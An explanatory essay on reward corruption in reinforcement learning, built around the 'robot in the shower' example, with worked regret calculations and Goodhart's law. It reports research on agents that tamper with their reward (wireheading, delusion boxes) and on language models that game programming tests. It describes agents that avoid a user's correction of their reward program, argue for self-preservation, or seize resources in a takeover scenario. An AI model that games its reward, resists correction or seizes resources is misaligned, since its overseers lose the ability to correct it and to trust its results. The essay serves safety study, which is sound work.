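# When a sensor error makes an agent prefer a state of low true reward

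## The robot in the shower: an agent drawn to a false reading

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models, but it is useful only to the extent that the reward reflects what they want. The reward can be wrong because of a bug in the program that computes it, a misjudgement by the person who awards it, or a fault in the sensor that measures it. The agent can then receive a high reward for something its designers consider worthless.

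*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers a fault in its reward sensor. Standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor, or makes the software behind it overrun its memory, and the robot then gets the maximum reward even though it does no housework there.

The robot in the shower is a thought experiment by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University and Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind. Most earlier writing on false rewards had concerned very capable machines that seize control of their own reward. The five researchers wanted to treat that case and much simpler faults, such as a short circuit in a wet bathroom, as one problem, and then to work out how badly different kinds of agent fare under it.

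### States, rewards and policies

Barto describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step, the agent receives some representation of its current state and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. For the house robot, a state can be the room it is in, and the actions are walking to a neighbouring room or staying put. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. Learning changes the policy to increase the total reward.

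The shower example involves two kinds of reward. The true reward of a state is the score it deserves by the designers' intentions, which the agent does not see directly. The observed reward is the score the agent receives through its sensor or evaluation program. In most rooms the two agree. A state where they differ is called a corrupt state, and a systematic difference between them is called reward corruption, whatever its cause. In the shorter conference version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues write that the shower gives the robot "maximum reward". The longer report has "maximum observed reward", which is more precise because the true reward in the shower never changes.

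### The example in numbers

Some invented figures show why the agent chooses the shower. Suppose the true reward for cleaning the kitchen is 0.8 per time step, and the sensor there correctly reads 0.8. In the shower the true reward is 0, but the sensor reads 1. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying each one by a fixed discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, which Everitt and colleagues use in their simulations, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

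| The robot stays in | Observed reward per step | Observed value | True reward per step | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the shower | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| the kitchen | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 |

An agent that maximises observed value picks the shower, by 10 to 8, and gives up all the true value it could have had.

The robot will also walk some distance to reach the shower. If it is already in the kitchen, it can expect a value of 8 by staying. A shower two unrewarded steps away is worth 10 × 0.81 = 8.1, so the robot goes. At three steps the shower is worth 7.29, so the robot stays. If the discount factor is raised to 0.99, the two values become 80 and 100, and the robot will cross up to 22 unrewarded steps to reach the false reading. The longer horizon draws the robot to the fault from further away, even though designers usually want an agent to plan further ahead.

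"Prefer" here means only that the policy ranks one state above another. A table that lists 10 for one state and 8 for another, plus a rule that picks the larger number, is enough to produce a preference. The robot need not like water or want reward for its own sake. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training with reward does not generally produce agents that seek reward. It strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, so a robot rewarded for putting away trash acquires trash-collecting habits. Turner accepts that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that real agents do not meet, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The arithmetic above therefore applies to a particular kind of robot, one that has stood in the shower, recorded the reading, and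 now goes wherever its estimate is highest.

For such a robot, the size of the error matters less than where it puts the shower in the ranking. If the wet sensor read 0.79, the error would be large, but the robot would stay in the kitchen and lose nothing. At 0.81, it would go to the shower and lose everything. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that maximising a proxy, or stand-in, for the true reward can go wrong in this way when a bad option has a higher proxy reward than the truly best one. The paper also shows that a smaller error can still do harm. If the bad option's reading is below that of the best option but above the agent's current average, the policy can stall near the bad option while it is still improving. A shower that reads 0.79 could therefore delay a robot that has not finished learning.

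### One false state in a hundred

In a house with a hundred states, of which only the shower is corrupt, an agent that moves at random and visits every state equally often spends 1% of its time in the shower. Its average observed reward exceeds its average true reward by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice. An agent that maximises observed reward stays in the shower once it has found it, and the gap becomes 1. The sensor fault is the same in both cases, but the second agent's choice to stay makes the gap a hundred times larger.

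Routine checks are unlikely to catch this kind of error. An inspector who tested twenty of the hundred states at random would miss the shower four times in five. Summary statistics do no better. If the other 99 states are measured correctly and their true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the correlation between observed and true reward is about 0.91. In most fields, a measure that good would pass as reliable, even though the state it ranks highest has no true reward.

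*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example with the same structure, in which a text generator has three possible outputs. It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks sound in everyday use. Training that pushes towards the highest score moves the generator to the rare third output, which has the lowest true value but scores 0.02 higher than the first.

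Everitt and colleagues remark that in their examples the agent prefers precisely the corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if corrupt states were scattered at random. But the location of the fault can be a complete accident, as it is in the shower. A fault that raises a state's reading to the maximum makes the agent rank that state highest, wherever the fault occurs.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern in past data tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then popularised the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Everitt and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this would defeat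 the purpose of reinforcement learning, which works by turning a measure into a target. They adopt a softer reading, in which reward can remain a good measure as long as the agent does not optimise it too hard.

How hard is too hard depends on the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to the correlation between measure and goal when one keeps only the highest-scoring options. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, the correlation fades so slowly that selection does little harm. If very large errors are more common than that, the correlation among the top options can fall to zero or turn negative, and pushing the measure higher then lowers the goal. Their rough guide for such thick-tailed errors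 is severe:

- with a correlation of 0.9, one should not select more narrowly than the top 49% of options;
- with 0.99, the limit is the top 14%;
- selecting the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995.

These results mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is not exactly true of the house robot. But its errors do have the dangerous shape, with none in 99 states and an enormous one in the hundredth. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the corresponding effect in a wide range of simulated environments, where optimising an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowered performance on the true objective.

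Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. The shower is a case of the extremal mechanism, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. One of their examples, a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate, closely resembles the robot's sensor. The gauge may work well below that speed, just as the robot's sensor may work well in a dry room.

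### Noise and systematic error

Every sensor is a little noisy, and reinforcement learning copes with that. Suppose readings in the kitchen scatter around a true reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of a hundred readings will typically be within about 0.03 of the true reward, and the average of ten thousand within about 0.003. A run of high readings may temporarily make a low-reward room look like the best one. But because the agent goes to the room with the highest estimate, it then takes more readings there, and the estimate drops back.

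The sensor reports a reward of 1 every time the agent visits the shower, so with repeated visits the agent becomes more confident in its estimate, but the estimate doesn't become more accurate. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary noise. Most methods allow for a noisy reward, but they assume that the readings are unbiased, meaning right on average. Readings in a corrupt state are biased, so more visits don't correct the estimate.

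The same division now matters in training language models. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program called a verifier, which awards 1 to an answer it accepts and 0 to one it rejects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call a verifier's errors random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is truly right. Errors are systematic if their probability also depends on the question or the wording of the answer, for instance because the verifier accepts anything that contains a certain keyword. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, but the rate of systematic errors can rise because the model may learn to trigger them, just as the share of false readings in the hundred-state house rises from 1% to 100% when a maximiser replaces the random walker.

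Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. One model they cite was trained with the rewards of 40% of its questions flipped at random and still reached 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% without the noise. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which they also cite, a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python" left a model with 0.6% correct answers, against 85.6% with a sound verifier. Random errors give a model no consistent mistake to exploit, but they can still do serious damage. Gupta and Joshi also cite a model that collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped.

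The direction of the error also matters. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examines language models that grade their own answers and finds that, for the same total error, too much reward does far more damage than too little. The house example shows why one would expect this. If a fault made the kitchen read 0, the robot would move to the next best room. If that room were worth 0.75, the robot would lose 0.05 per step. In the shower, it loses 0.8 per step. A falsely high reading draws the agent away from every good state, whereas a falsely low one drives it away from only one.

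### Four causes of a false reward

The shower is the second of four examples with which Everitt and colleagues open their paper.

| Example | Where the fault lies | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | in the rule for awarding points | circles a lagoon hitting the same targets, and loses every race |
| Shower | in the sensor | stands where the sensor fails |
| Wireheading | in the agent's access to its own reward channel | hijacks the channel and gives itself the maximum |
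| Misread human | in the interpretation of a person's actions | overrates a state it wrongly thinks the person wants to stay in |

In the boat race, which the researchers Dario Amodei and Jack Clark observed in a real game-playing agent, the scoring worked exactly as written, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Wireheading requires the agent to interfere with the machinery that produces its reward. A similar idea is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In the last example, the agent receives no reward signal. It watches a human supervisor, infers what the human values from the supervisor's choices, and systematically misreads one of those choices.

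In all four examples, the agent's evidence indicates that some state, or group of states, gives more reward than it truly does, and the agent's own optimising leads it there. Everitt and colleagues can therefore describe them with one formal model, in which a single function turns true rewards into observed ones. They considered assuming that observed reward always stays within some small amount of true reward, but dropped the idea because the errors in all four examples are too large.

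The shower is easy to confuse with wireheading because both end with the reward signal at its maximum and little or no useful work, but the agent gets there differently. Overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions, as Everitt and colleagues note, while a robot can get wet by accident. It might first enter the shower to scrub the tiles. The sensor shorts and reads 1, and the learning rule raises its estimate for that spot, just as it raised the estimate for the kitchen after an accurate reading of 0.8.

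The robot in the original example does not need to understand what has happened to its wiring, although the word "discovers" suggests that it does. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, by Poole and Mackworth, describes a learner in a simple game with prizes and damage. The learner is given only the number of states (250) and actions (4), its current state, and the reward it receives each time. A house robot of this type has no concept of a sensor, so it cannot intend to cheat. To come to prefer the shower, it needs only to reach it, register the reward there, and be able to go back.

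## Which kinds of agent would choose the false reading

The house robot goes to the shower because its rule compares only rewards, so an agent built to pursue something else might not go there. Laurent Orseau, one of the five researchers behind the shower example, had already examined this possibility with Mark Ring in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They compared four imaginary agents that can all falsify their own observations, and argued that three of them would do so.

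### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment and a delusion box. Everything the agent observes comes from the inner environment through the box. Each action combines an ordinary move, which affects the inner environment, with a short program, which the box runs on the next observation. At the start, the box leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box's existence highly probable.

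The shower is a crude delusion box that always replaces the reward reading with 1 and leaves the robot's other observations unchanged.

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a perfect planner. Such an agent considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives each a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it in full, but it is useful for finding out whether better planning would cure the problem. The four differ in what they count as utility:

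- The reward-seeking agent counts the reward it observes at each step.
- The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations match a fixed goal, and sooner is better.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent scores higher the more possible environments it has ruled out by some distant step.

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r the reward it expects per step if the box exists but it does not use it. If it programs the box to report 1, it gets 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't. Using the box is therefore worth at least P. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists. For the case where there is no box, Ring and Orseau generously assume that ordinary work earns the maximum of 1. Leaving the box alone is then worth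 at most P·r + (1 − P). The agent is certain to use the box once

P > P·r + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, when r = 0.6, and about 0.83 when r = 0.8, as in the kitchen. A higher reward for honest work raises the threshold, but certainty about the box would still be enough unless that reward were a perfect 1.

The derivation strongly favors honest work, so a real reward-seeker would switch sooner. If work yields a reward of 0.6 whether or not there is a box, the threshold drops to 0.6. If the agent also plans ten steps ahead and can return to work after a failed attempt, it risks 0.6 once to gain 0.4 ten times, so a probability of 0.13 is enough. The house robot is in this last situation because it can always walk out of the shower again. After one visit, its P is close to 1, which is above either threshold.

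The goal-seeking agent chooses false observations even more readily. Suppose its goal takes ten steps of real work, but three steps of fake observations would pass the test for success. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a monotonous sequence, because it might fail to predict the real world.

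Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not choose the false reading. It gains by ruling out environments, which it can do only with observations that would have differed in a different world. The output of a program the agent wrote itself is the same in every world that contains a delusion box, so seeing that output can confirm that there is a box but gives the agent no information about what lies behind it. A knowledge-seeking house robot might learn something from the wet sensor once or twice, and would then leave the shower. It would not necessarily do any housework, though, because it has nothing more to learn from a kitchen it has already studied.

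Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. The result for the knowledge-seeker is among the looser ones. They argue only that an ideal version, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

In Ring and Orseau's analysis, a reward-seeker that has taken control of its reward can falsify the reward number alone and keep an accurate view of everything else, whereas the goal- and prediction-seekers generally have to give up accurate observations. If the environment can also alter the agent's code, the reward stays at 1 for as long as the code stays intact. In a simplified case, they show that the ideal reward-seeker then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. By that argument, a capable enough robot in the shower would stay there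 and keep people from turning off the water.

### Utility that depends on a model of the world

The three agents that use the box all have utilities that depend on what they observe, which the box controls. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that utility should depend on the agent's model of the world instead. The agent would use its observations to work out what state the world is in, and then score that state.

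*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) expresses the difference in two formulas. A reward-maximising agent values an action by summing, over every state s and reading r that might follow, the probability of s times the probability of r in s times r. An agent of Hibbard's type sums, over every state s, the probability of s times u(s), where u is its utility function. The reading does not appear in the second formula. Using this formula, the house robot would predict that stepping into the shower leads to a state with a wet robot and dirty dishes, which u scores at 0. The kitchen scores 0.8, so the robot stays there, whatever the sensor would have reported.

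The drawback is that someone has to write u. Designers often use reward because they can recognise good work but can't define it, and "a well-kept house" is hard to write as a formula. The formula would also have to refer to the agent's internal description of the world. If that description is spread across the connections of a neural network, the designers may not know which part of it represents a clean floor.

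The proposal also relies on the model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) accepts this but doesn't regard it as a special weakness, because an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways. Hibbard points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors but less convincing for a small, lasting one. If water damage left the robot's camera stuck on its last picture of a clean kitchen, and the robot's model treated that picture as a live view, the robot would stop cleaning while getting almost everything else right.

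### Reward as evidence of value

A year before co-writing the shower paper, Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning to avoid having to specify u by hand. The agent starts with many candidate utility functions and treats each reward as evidence about which one is true. The designers still give rewards as usual, and the agent tries to maximise the true utility function.

On its own, this does not change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses: with 99% probability its owners value the shower at 0, and with 1% probability they value it at 1. Under both, they value the kitchen at 0.8. The robot knows that a wet sensor always reads 1, so it predicts that once it is in the shower, all the evidence will favour the 1% hypothesis, under which the shower is worth 1. It therefore goes to the shower. Everitt and Hutter prove that, whatever the numbers, without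 a further restriction the agent assigns every action the same value that an ordinary reward-maximiser would. In their example, a chess program deliberately loses and sets its sensor to report a win, which it treats as proof that losing was the goal.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state an action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward twice, once from what it knows about how the sensor behaves and once from its current beliefs about what is valuable. It may take the action only if the two predictions match. In the shower, the first prediction is a reward of 1 with certainty, but the second gives that reward only a 1% chance, so the restriction rules the shower out. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the permitted actions, the agent ranks states by their expected utility under its present beliefs, and so gains nothing by manipulating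 the evidence.

A toy version had twenty states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings: accurate, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent could choose only among states with an accurate sensor.

The proof that the agent learns the right values needs one more assumption, which Everitt and Hutter call very natural: the sensor reports accurately unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. The shower example violates this assumption. A robot that goes in to scrub the tiles doesn't know that the sensor will short-circuit. Its two predictions match, so the restriction lets it enter. The sensor reads 1, and the robot, trusting it, concludes that its owners value the shower at 1. On the next visit both predictions are 1,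 so the restriction does not keep the robot out.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a single action followed by a single reward. But it shows that a safeguard against deliberate deception can fail when a sensor error is accidental. The 2017 paper also proves that treating reward as evidence can still fail in general.

### Tracing the path from action to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2019) maps the routes by which an action can raise the reward, using diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent has an incentive to change something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Even with such a chain, there may be no incentive, depending on the probabilities and rewards involved.

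Two chains matter for the house robot:

- action → state of the house → sensor reading → reward
- action → condition of the sensor → sensor reading → reward

The designers want the robot to raise its reward by way of the house. The shower raises it by way of the sensor.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the inputs to that program. In the original shower example, water could corrupt the program by making the software overrun its memory, or it could short-circuit the sensor, so that the program still works but receives false data. The short circuit closely resembles one of their hypothetical cases, in which a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

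An idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2007 is meant to protect the reward program. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores the predictions with its current reward program, before any plan has changed that program. If a robot's software would crash in the shower, the robot runs its intact program on the predicted scene of dirty dishes and gets 0. The reward that the crashed program would have reported doesn't affect the choice.

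An agent that foresees changes to its reward program may try to prevent them, including corrections. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which the agent should collect diamonds, but its program at first rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the program. An agent that plans for this change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that plans as if its program will never change passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that protects its reward program from accidents and one that lets people repair it.

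None of this helps with the short circuit, because the intact program still returns 1 when given a predicted reading of 1 from a wet sensor. For this case, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea of computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the house instead of directly from the reading. The reading can then affect the reward only by changing those beliefs. A robot with a good model will infer that the sensor is wet, not that the house is clean.

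| Remedy | If the shower corrupts the program | If the shower corrupts the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Score predictions with the present program | cuts the path | leaves the path open |
| Compute reward from beliefs about the house | leaves the path open | cuts the path if the beliefs are accurate |
| Do both | cuts the path | cuts the path if the beliefs are accurate |

An agent's beliefs can stay accurate only if its observations sometimes show how the work is really going. In a second grid example, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It saw the real diamonds beforehand and can clear the lens later, so keeping track of where they are helps a model predict its observations. The house robot is in a similar position if its camera works and its sensor recovers when dry. If it could only ever perceive housework through the faulty sensor, nothing in its beliefs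 would indicate the error.

Everitt and colleagues also show that a reward program with access to the full record of actions and observations could, in principle, avoid the problem. It could reward the robot only while the record matched a policy known to do the job. But designers who could write down that policy would have little need for reinforcement learning.

All these remedies require an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions. They don't work for the simple robot that keeps only an average reading for each room, because it has no predicted scene to score.

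### The case that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the false reading. A reward signals that something in the world is satisfactory. An agent that has to work out what that something is may conclude that it is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can prove the agent wrong.

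Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for a general audience in an article on the technology site The Decoder. In their example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is, and an agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as its reward. Two theories fit everything the agent has experienced. Either reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera records. A rational agent will test them if the test takes little effort, for example by holding a sheet of paper showing a 1 in front of the camera. Its reward is then 1, whatever the box displays, so the theory about the box is false. From then on the agent works to keep a 1 in the camera's view.

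Like the sheet of paper, getting wet lets the house robot test whether its reward comes from housework or from the sensor. Both explanations make the same predictions in a dry house. In the shower their predictions differ, and the sensor explanation is right because the reward the agent receives does come from the sensor. The designers' mistake was to expect an agent that pursues the sensor reading to care about the housework.

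Cohen and Hutter extend the argument far beyond the bathroom example. Something could always damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce that risk a little. An agent powerful enough to outcompete humanity would therefore take the energy that people need to live.

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), defends one by one. In simplified form:

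1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the theory that reward is the physical signal.
4. An experiment to separate the two theories is possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
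6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in a contest that it is possible to win.

Several of these assumptions are open to doubt, as Cohen accepts. A program that has seen only chessboards would probably favour the theory that reward comes from winning, contrary to the third assumption. The fourth looks weaker for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, since an experiment lasting one step takes up a large share of the steps it plans for. The house robot likewise ignored a distant shower when its discount factor was low. Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. That figure combines personal estimates, such as a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of the relevant agents, and the argument about the two theories does not depend on it.

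Cohen also criticizes the remedies that Everitt and colleagues propose. Cohen argues that tampering with the reward program is not a real problem for agents that plan with a model, because such an agent would try to change the program only if its model treated the program as changeable. Cohen also argues that the remedy for false inputs is unworkable because designers would have to supply a perfect model of the world by hand. This second criticism goes too far, since Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model. But they require a reward program that can read the model's beliefs correctly, and nobody has shown how to write one for a task as broad as keeping house.

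### Whether training produces such an agent

The agents discussed so far are designed to maximise something. Turner thinks training instils habits and does not generally produce such agents. A robot that has only ever received reward for cleaning may learn that a wet sensor reads 1, but nothing in its training has taught it to act on such facts. *Reward is not the optimization target* adds that a robot set on tidying would have a reason to stay out of the shower. It could foresee that the false reward would strengthen its habit of standing there, and that it would tidy less as a result.

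The essay has a narrower scope than its title suggests, because a note added in 2023 limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of the world. Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its own reward, but considers AIXI a poor guide to any system that people will actually train. Turner also does not deny that an agent that happens to press its reward button while exploring early in training would become more likely to press it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effect. The shower is like such a button, except that nobody knew it was there. Turner's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a robot that has never got wet would seek out the shower, but it offers little reassurance once the robot has got wet.

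Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward deliberately. For example, an agent that must play one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty attempts at each, has to work out what raises the score and then do that. Once it has learned this strategy, it will at least consider using it elsewhere. Turner also points to humans, who learn from reward in the brain but mostly don't make it their goal. Cohen answers that many human drives are innate, so people are a poor model of an agent trained by reward alone. The video-game argument shows that a versatile agent must be able to reason about where reward comes from, but not that it will put reward first when it already knows its task. A person, for example, can use a score to learn a game's rules and still refuse to cheat.

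*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why this dispute is so hard to settle. The same argument supports both reward-seeking and Turner's bundle of learned habits, because an agent with either would behave in ways that training rewards. In a house where the sensor never gets wet, a robot that pursues cleanliness and one that pursues the reading earn the same reward, so training favours neither. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adds further candidates, including agents that pursue a high return on each single action rather than on a whole episode. Redwood thinks these might be less likely to seize power, even though they would usually behave just like reward-seekers.

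Turner returned to the question in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. By then language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the answers that a test expected. Turner classes this as finding an unintended way to satisfy the task, not as pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. One commenter doubts that the difference matters much, except where a model can overwrite the reward number directly. Another discusses a program that was supposed to run fast but instead made its timer return zero, and counts the timer as an input to the reward function, "akin to a camera". On that view the short-circuited sensor is also an input, and a robot could exploit it without caring about the reward number.

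In the same post, Turner withdraws a 2022 argument that an agent would form other goals before it learned what reward was, so reward-seeking would come too late to dominate. Language models, however, have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

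A house robot controlled by a language model could learn from a repair manual that a wet sensor reports the maximum reward, so never having stood in the shower would be less of a protection. Whether it would then enter the shower depends on how strongly its beliefs about what earns reward affect its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that this influence grew during one OpenAI training run.

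## Why reward readings alone cannot reveal the error

A robot that learns about wet sensors from a repair manual has information from outside its reward channel. Without the manual, it has only its reward readings. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that no robot, however clever, can learn from these readings alone which rooms have high true reward. The proof is short but requires a formal model of the problem.

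### The corrupt reward MDP

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R(s), and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Everitt and colleagues take S and A to be finite and all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, has one extra part, a corruption function C that turns the true reward of a state into the observed reward:

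R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

The subscript means that the conversion can differ from state to state. For the house robot:

- C_shower(r) = 1 for every r, so the sensor reads 1 whatever the shower is worth;
- C_kitchen(r) = r, so the kitchen reading is correct.

A policy can use the whole history of states, actions and readings, but not the true rewards. In the model, the robot always knows which state it is in, and a given state always corrupts the reward in the same way.

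Regret measures how badly a policy does. Let G_t(μ, π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect to collect in world μ over t steps, without discounting. Then

Reg_t(μ, π) = max over π′ of G_t(μ, π′) − G_t(μ, π).

The best policy π′ is chosen with knowledge of which world the agent is in. If the robot stands in the shower for 100 steps when it could have earned 0.8 per step in the kitchen, its regret is 80. Even a good learner has some regret because it has to explore, but its regret per step should shrink towards zero over time. If it doesn't, the agent is still losing reward at the same rate after a million steps.

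The robot knows only that its world belongs to some class of possible worlds. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it would have in any world in that class.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen. Its reward readings are 1 for the shower and 0.8 for baking, and at least two possible worlds would produce them.

| Activity | Reading | True reward if the shower reading is false | True reward if the kitchen reading is false |
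|---|---|---|---|
| Showering | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A robot that always showers loses 0.8 per step if the shower reading is false. One that always bakes loses the same amount if the kitchen reading is false, because it earns 0.2 when it could have earned 1. If the robot spends a share p of its time in the shower, it loses an average of 0.8p per step if the shower reading is false and 0.8(1 − p) if the kitchen reading is false. These two losses always add up to 0.8, so the robot minimizes its worst-case loss by splitting its time equally, which loses 0.4 in either case.

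Switching activities based on the readings doesn't help. The readings are the same in each world, so the robot would switch the same way in both.

The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues generalises this example. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class of worlds includes every true reward function and every corruption function. Then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

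1. Take any world with true reward R and corruption function C. In its mirror world, the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function turns x into C_s(1 − x).
2. The reading in the mirror world is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the original.
3. The robot therefore behaves in the same way in both worlds. If it collects G in the original over t steps, it collects t − G in the mirror.
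4. Let M be the most true reward that any policy can collect in the original, and m the least. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror is then t − m.
5. The robot's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. The sum is M − m, whatever the policy, so at least one of the two regrets is (M − m)/2 or more.

M − m is also the most regret any policy could have in the original world. Choosing the world where this difference is largest completes the proof.

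The table above shows such a pair. In the mirror world the kitchen sensor is inverted, so a true reward of 0.2 produces a reading of 0.8. The proof holds for any memory, computing power or learning rule, so a more capable robot faces the same bound.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising. If any corruption function is possible, the readings have no connection to the true rewards.

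### Can any agent beat a random one?

In the conclusions of their longer report, Everitt and colleagues write that the theorem shows that "no agent can outperform a random agent". The conference version describes the theorem more exactly, as showing that any policy's regret is at most a factor of 2 better than the worst possible.

The looser summary is correct for averages. A robot that always showers earns 0 in one world and 1 in the other, while a robot that always bakes earns 0.8 and 0.2. Both average 0.5, as does every other policy, so a random agent does as well as any other if the two worlds are equally likely.

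Agents can differ, though, in how much they lose in the worst case. Suppose the robot has eleven actions, ten of which lead to the shower and one to the kitchen. If it picks actions at random, it spends 10/11 of its time in the shower and loses about 0.73 per step when the shower reading is false. A robot that divides its time equally between the two loses only 0.4. The random agent's worst-case loss is therefore not the lowest possible, but by the theorem it is at most twice the lowest.

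In a larger house, the worst-case loss is greater than the factor of two suggests. If the robot can move freely among a hundred rooms, it must spend at most 1% of its time in at least one of them. With unlimited corruption, its readings are compatible with a world where that room is worth 1 and all the others 0. In that world, the robot would lose at least 0.99 per step on average. Dividing its time equally among the rooms minimizes this worst-case loss.

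Research on monitored MDPs, where an agent doesn't always see its reward, uses a similar test. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a problem as solvable if one policy is optimal for all the reward functions the agent can't tell apart, and as "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for at least one of them. The shower and kitchen pair is unsolvable because no policy is optimal in both worlds.

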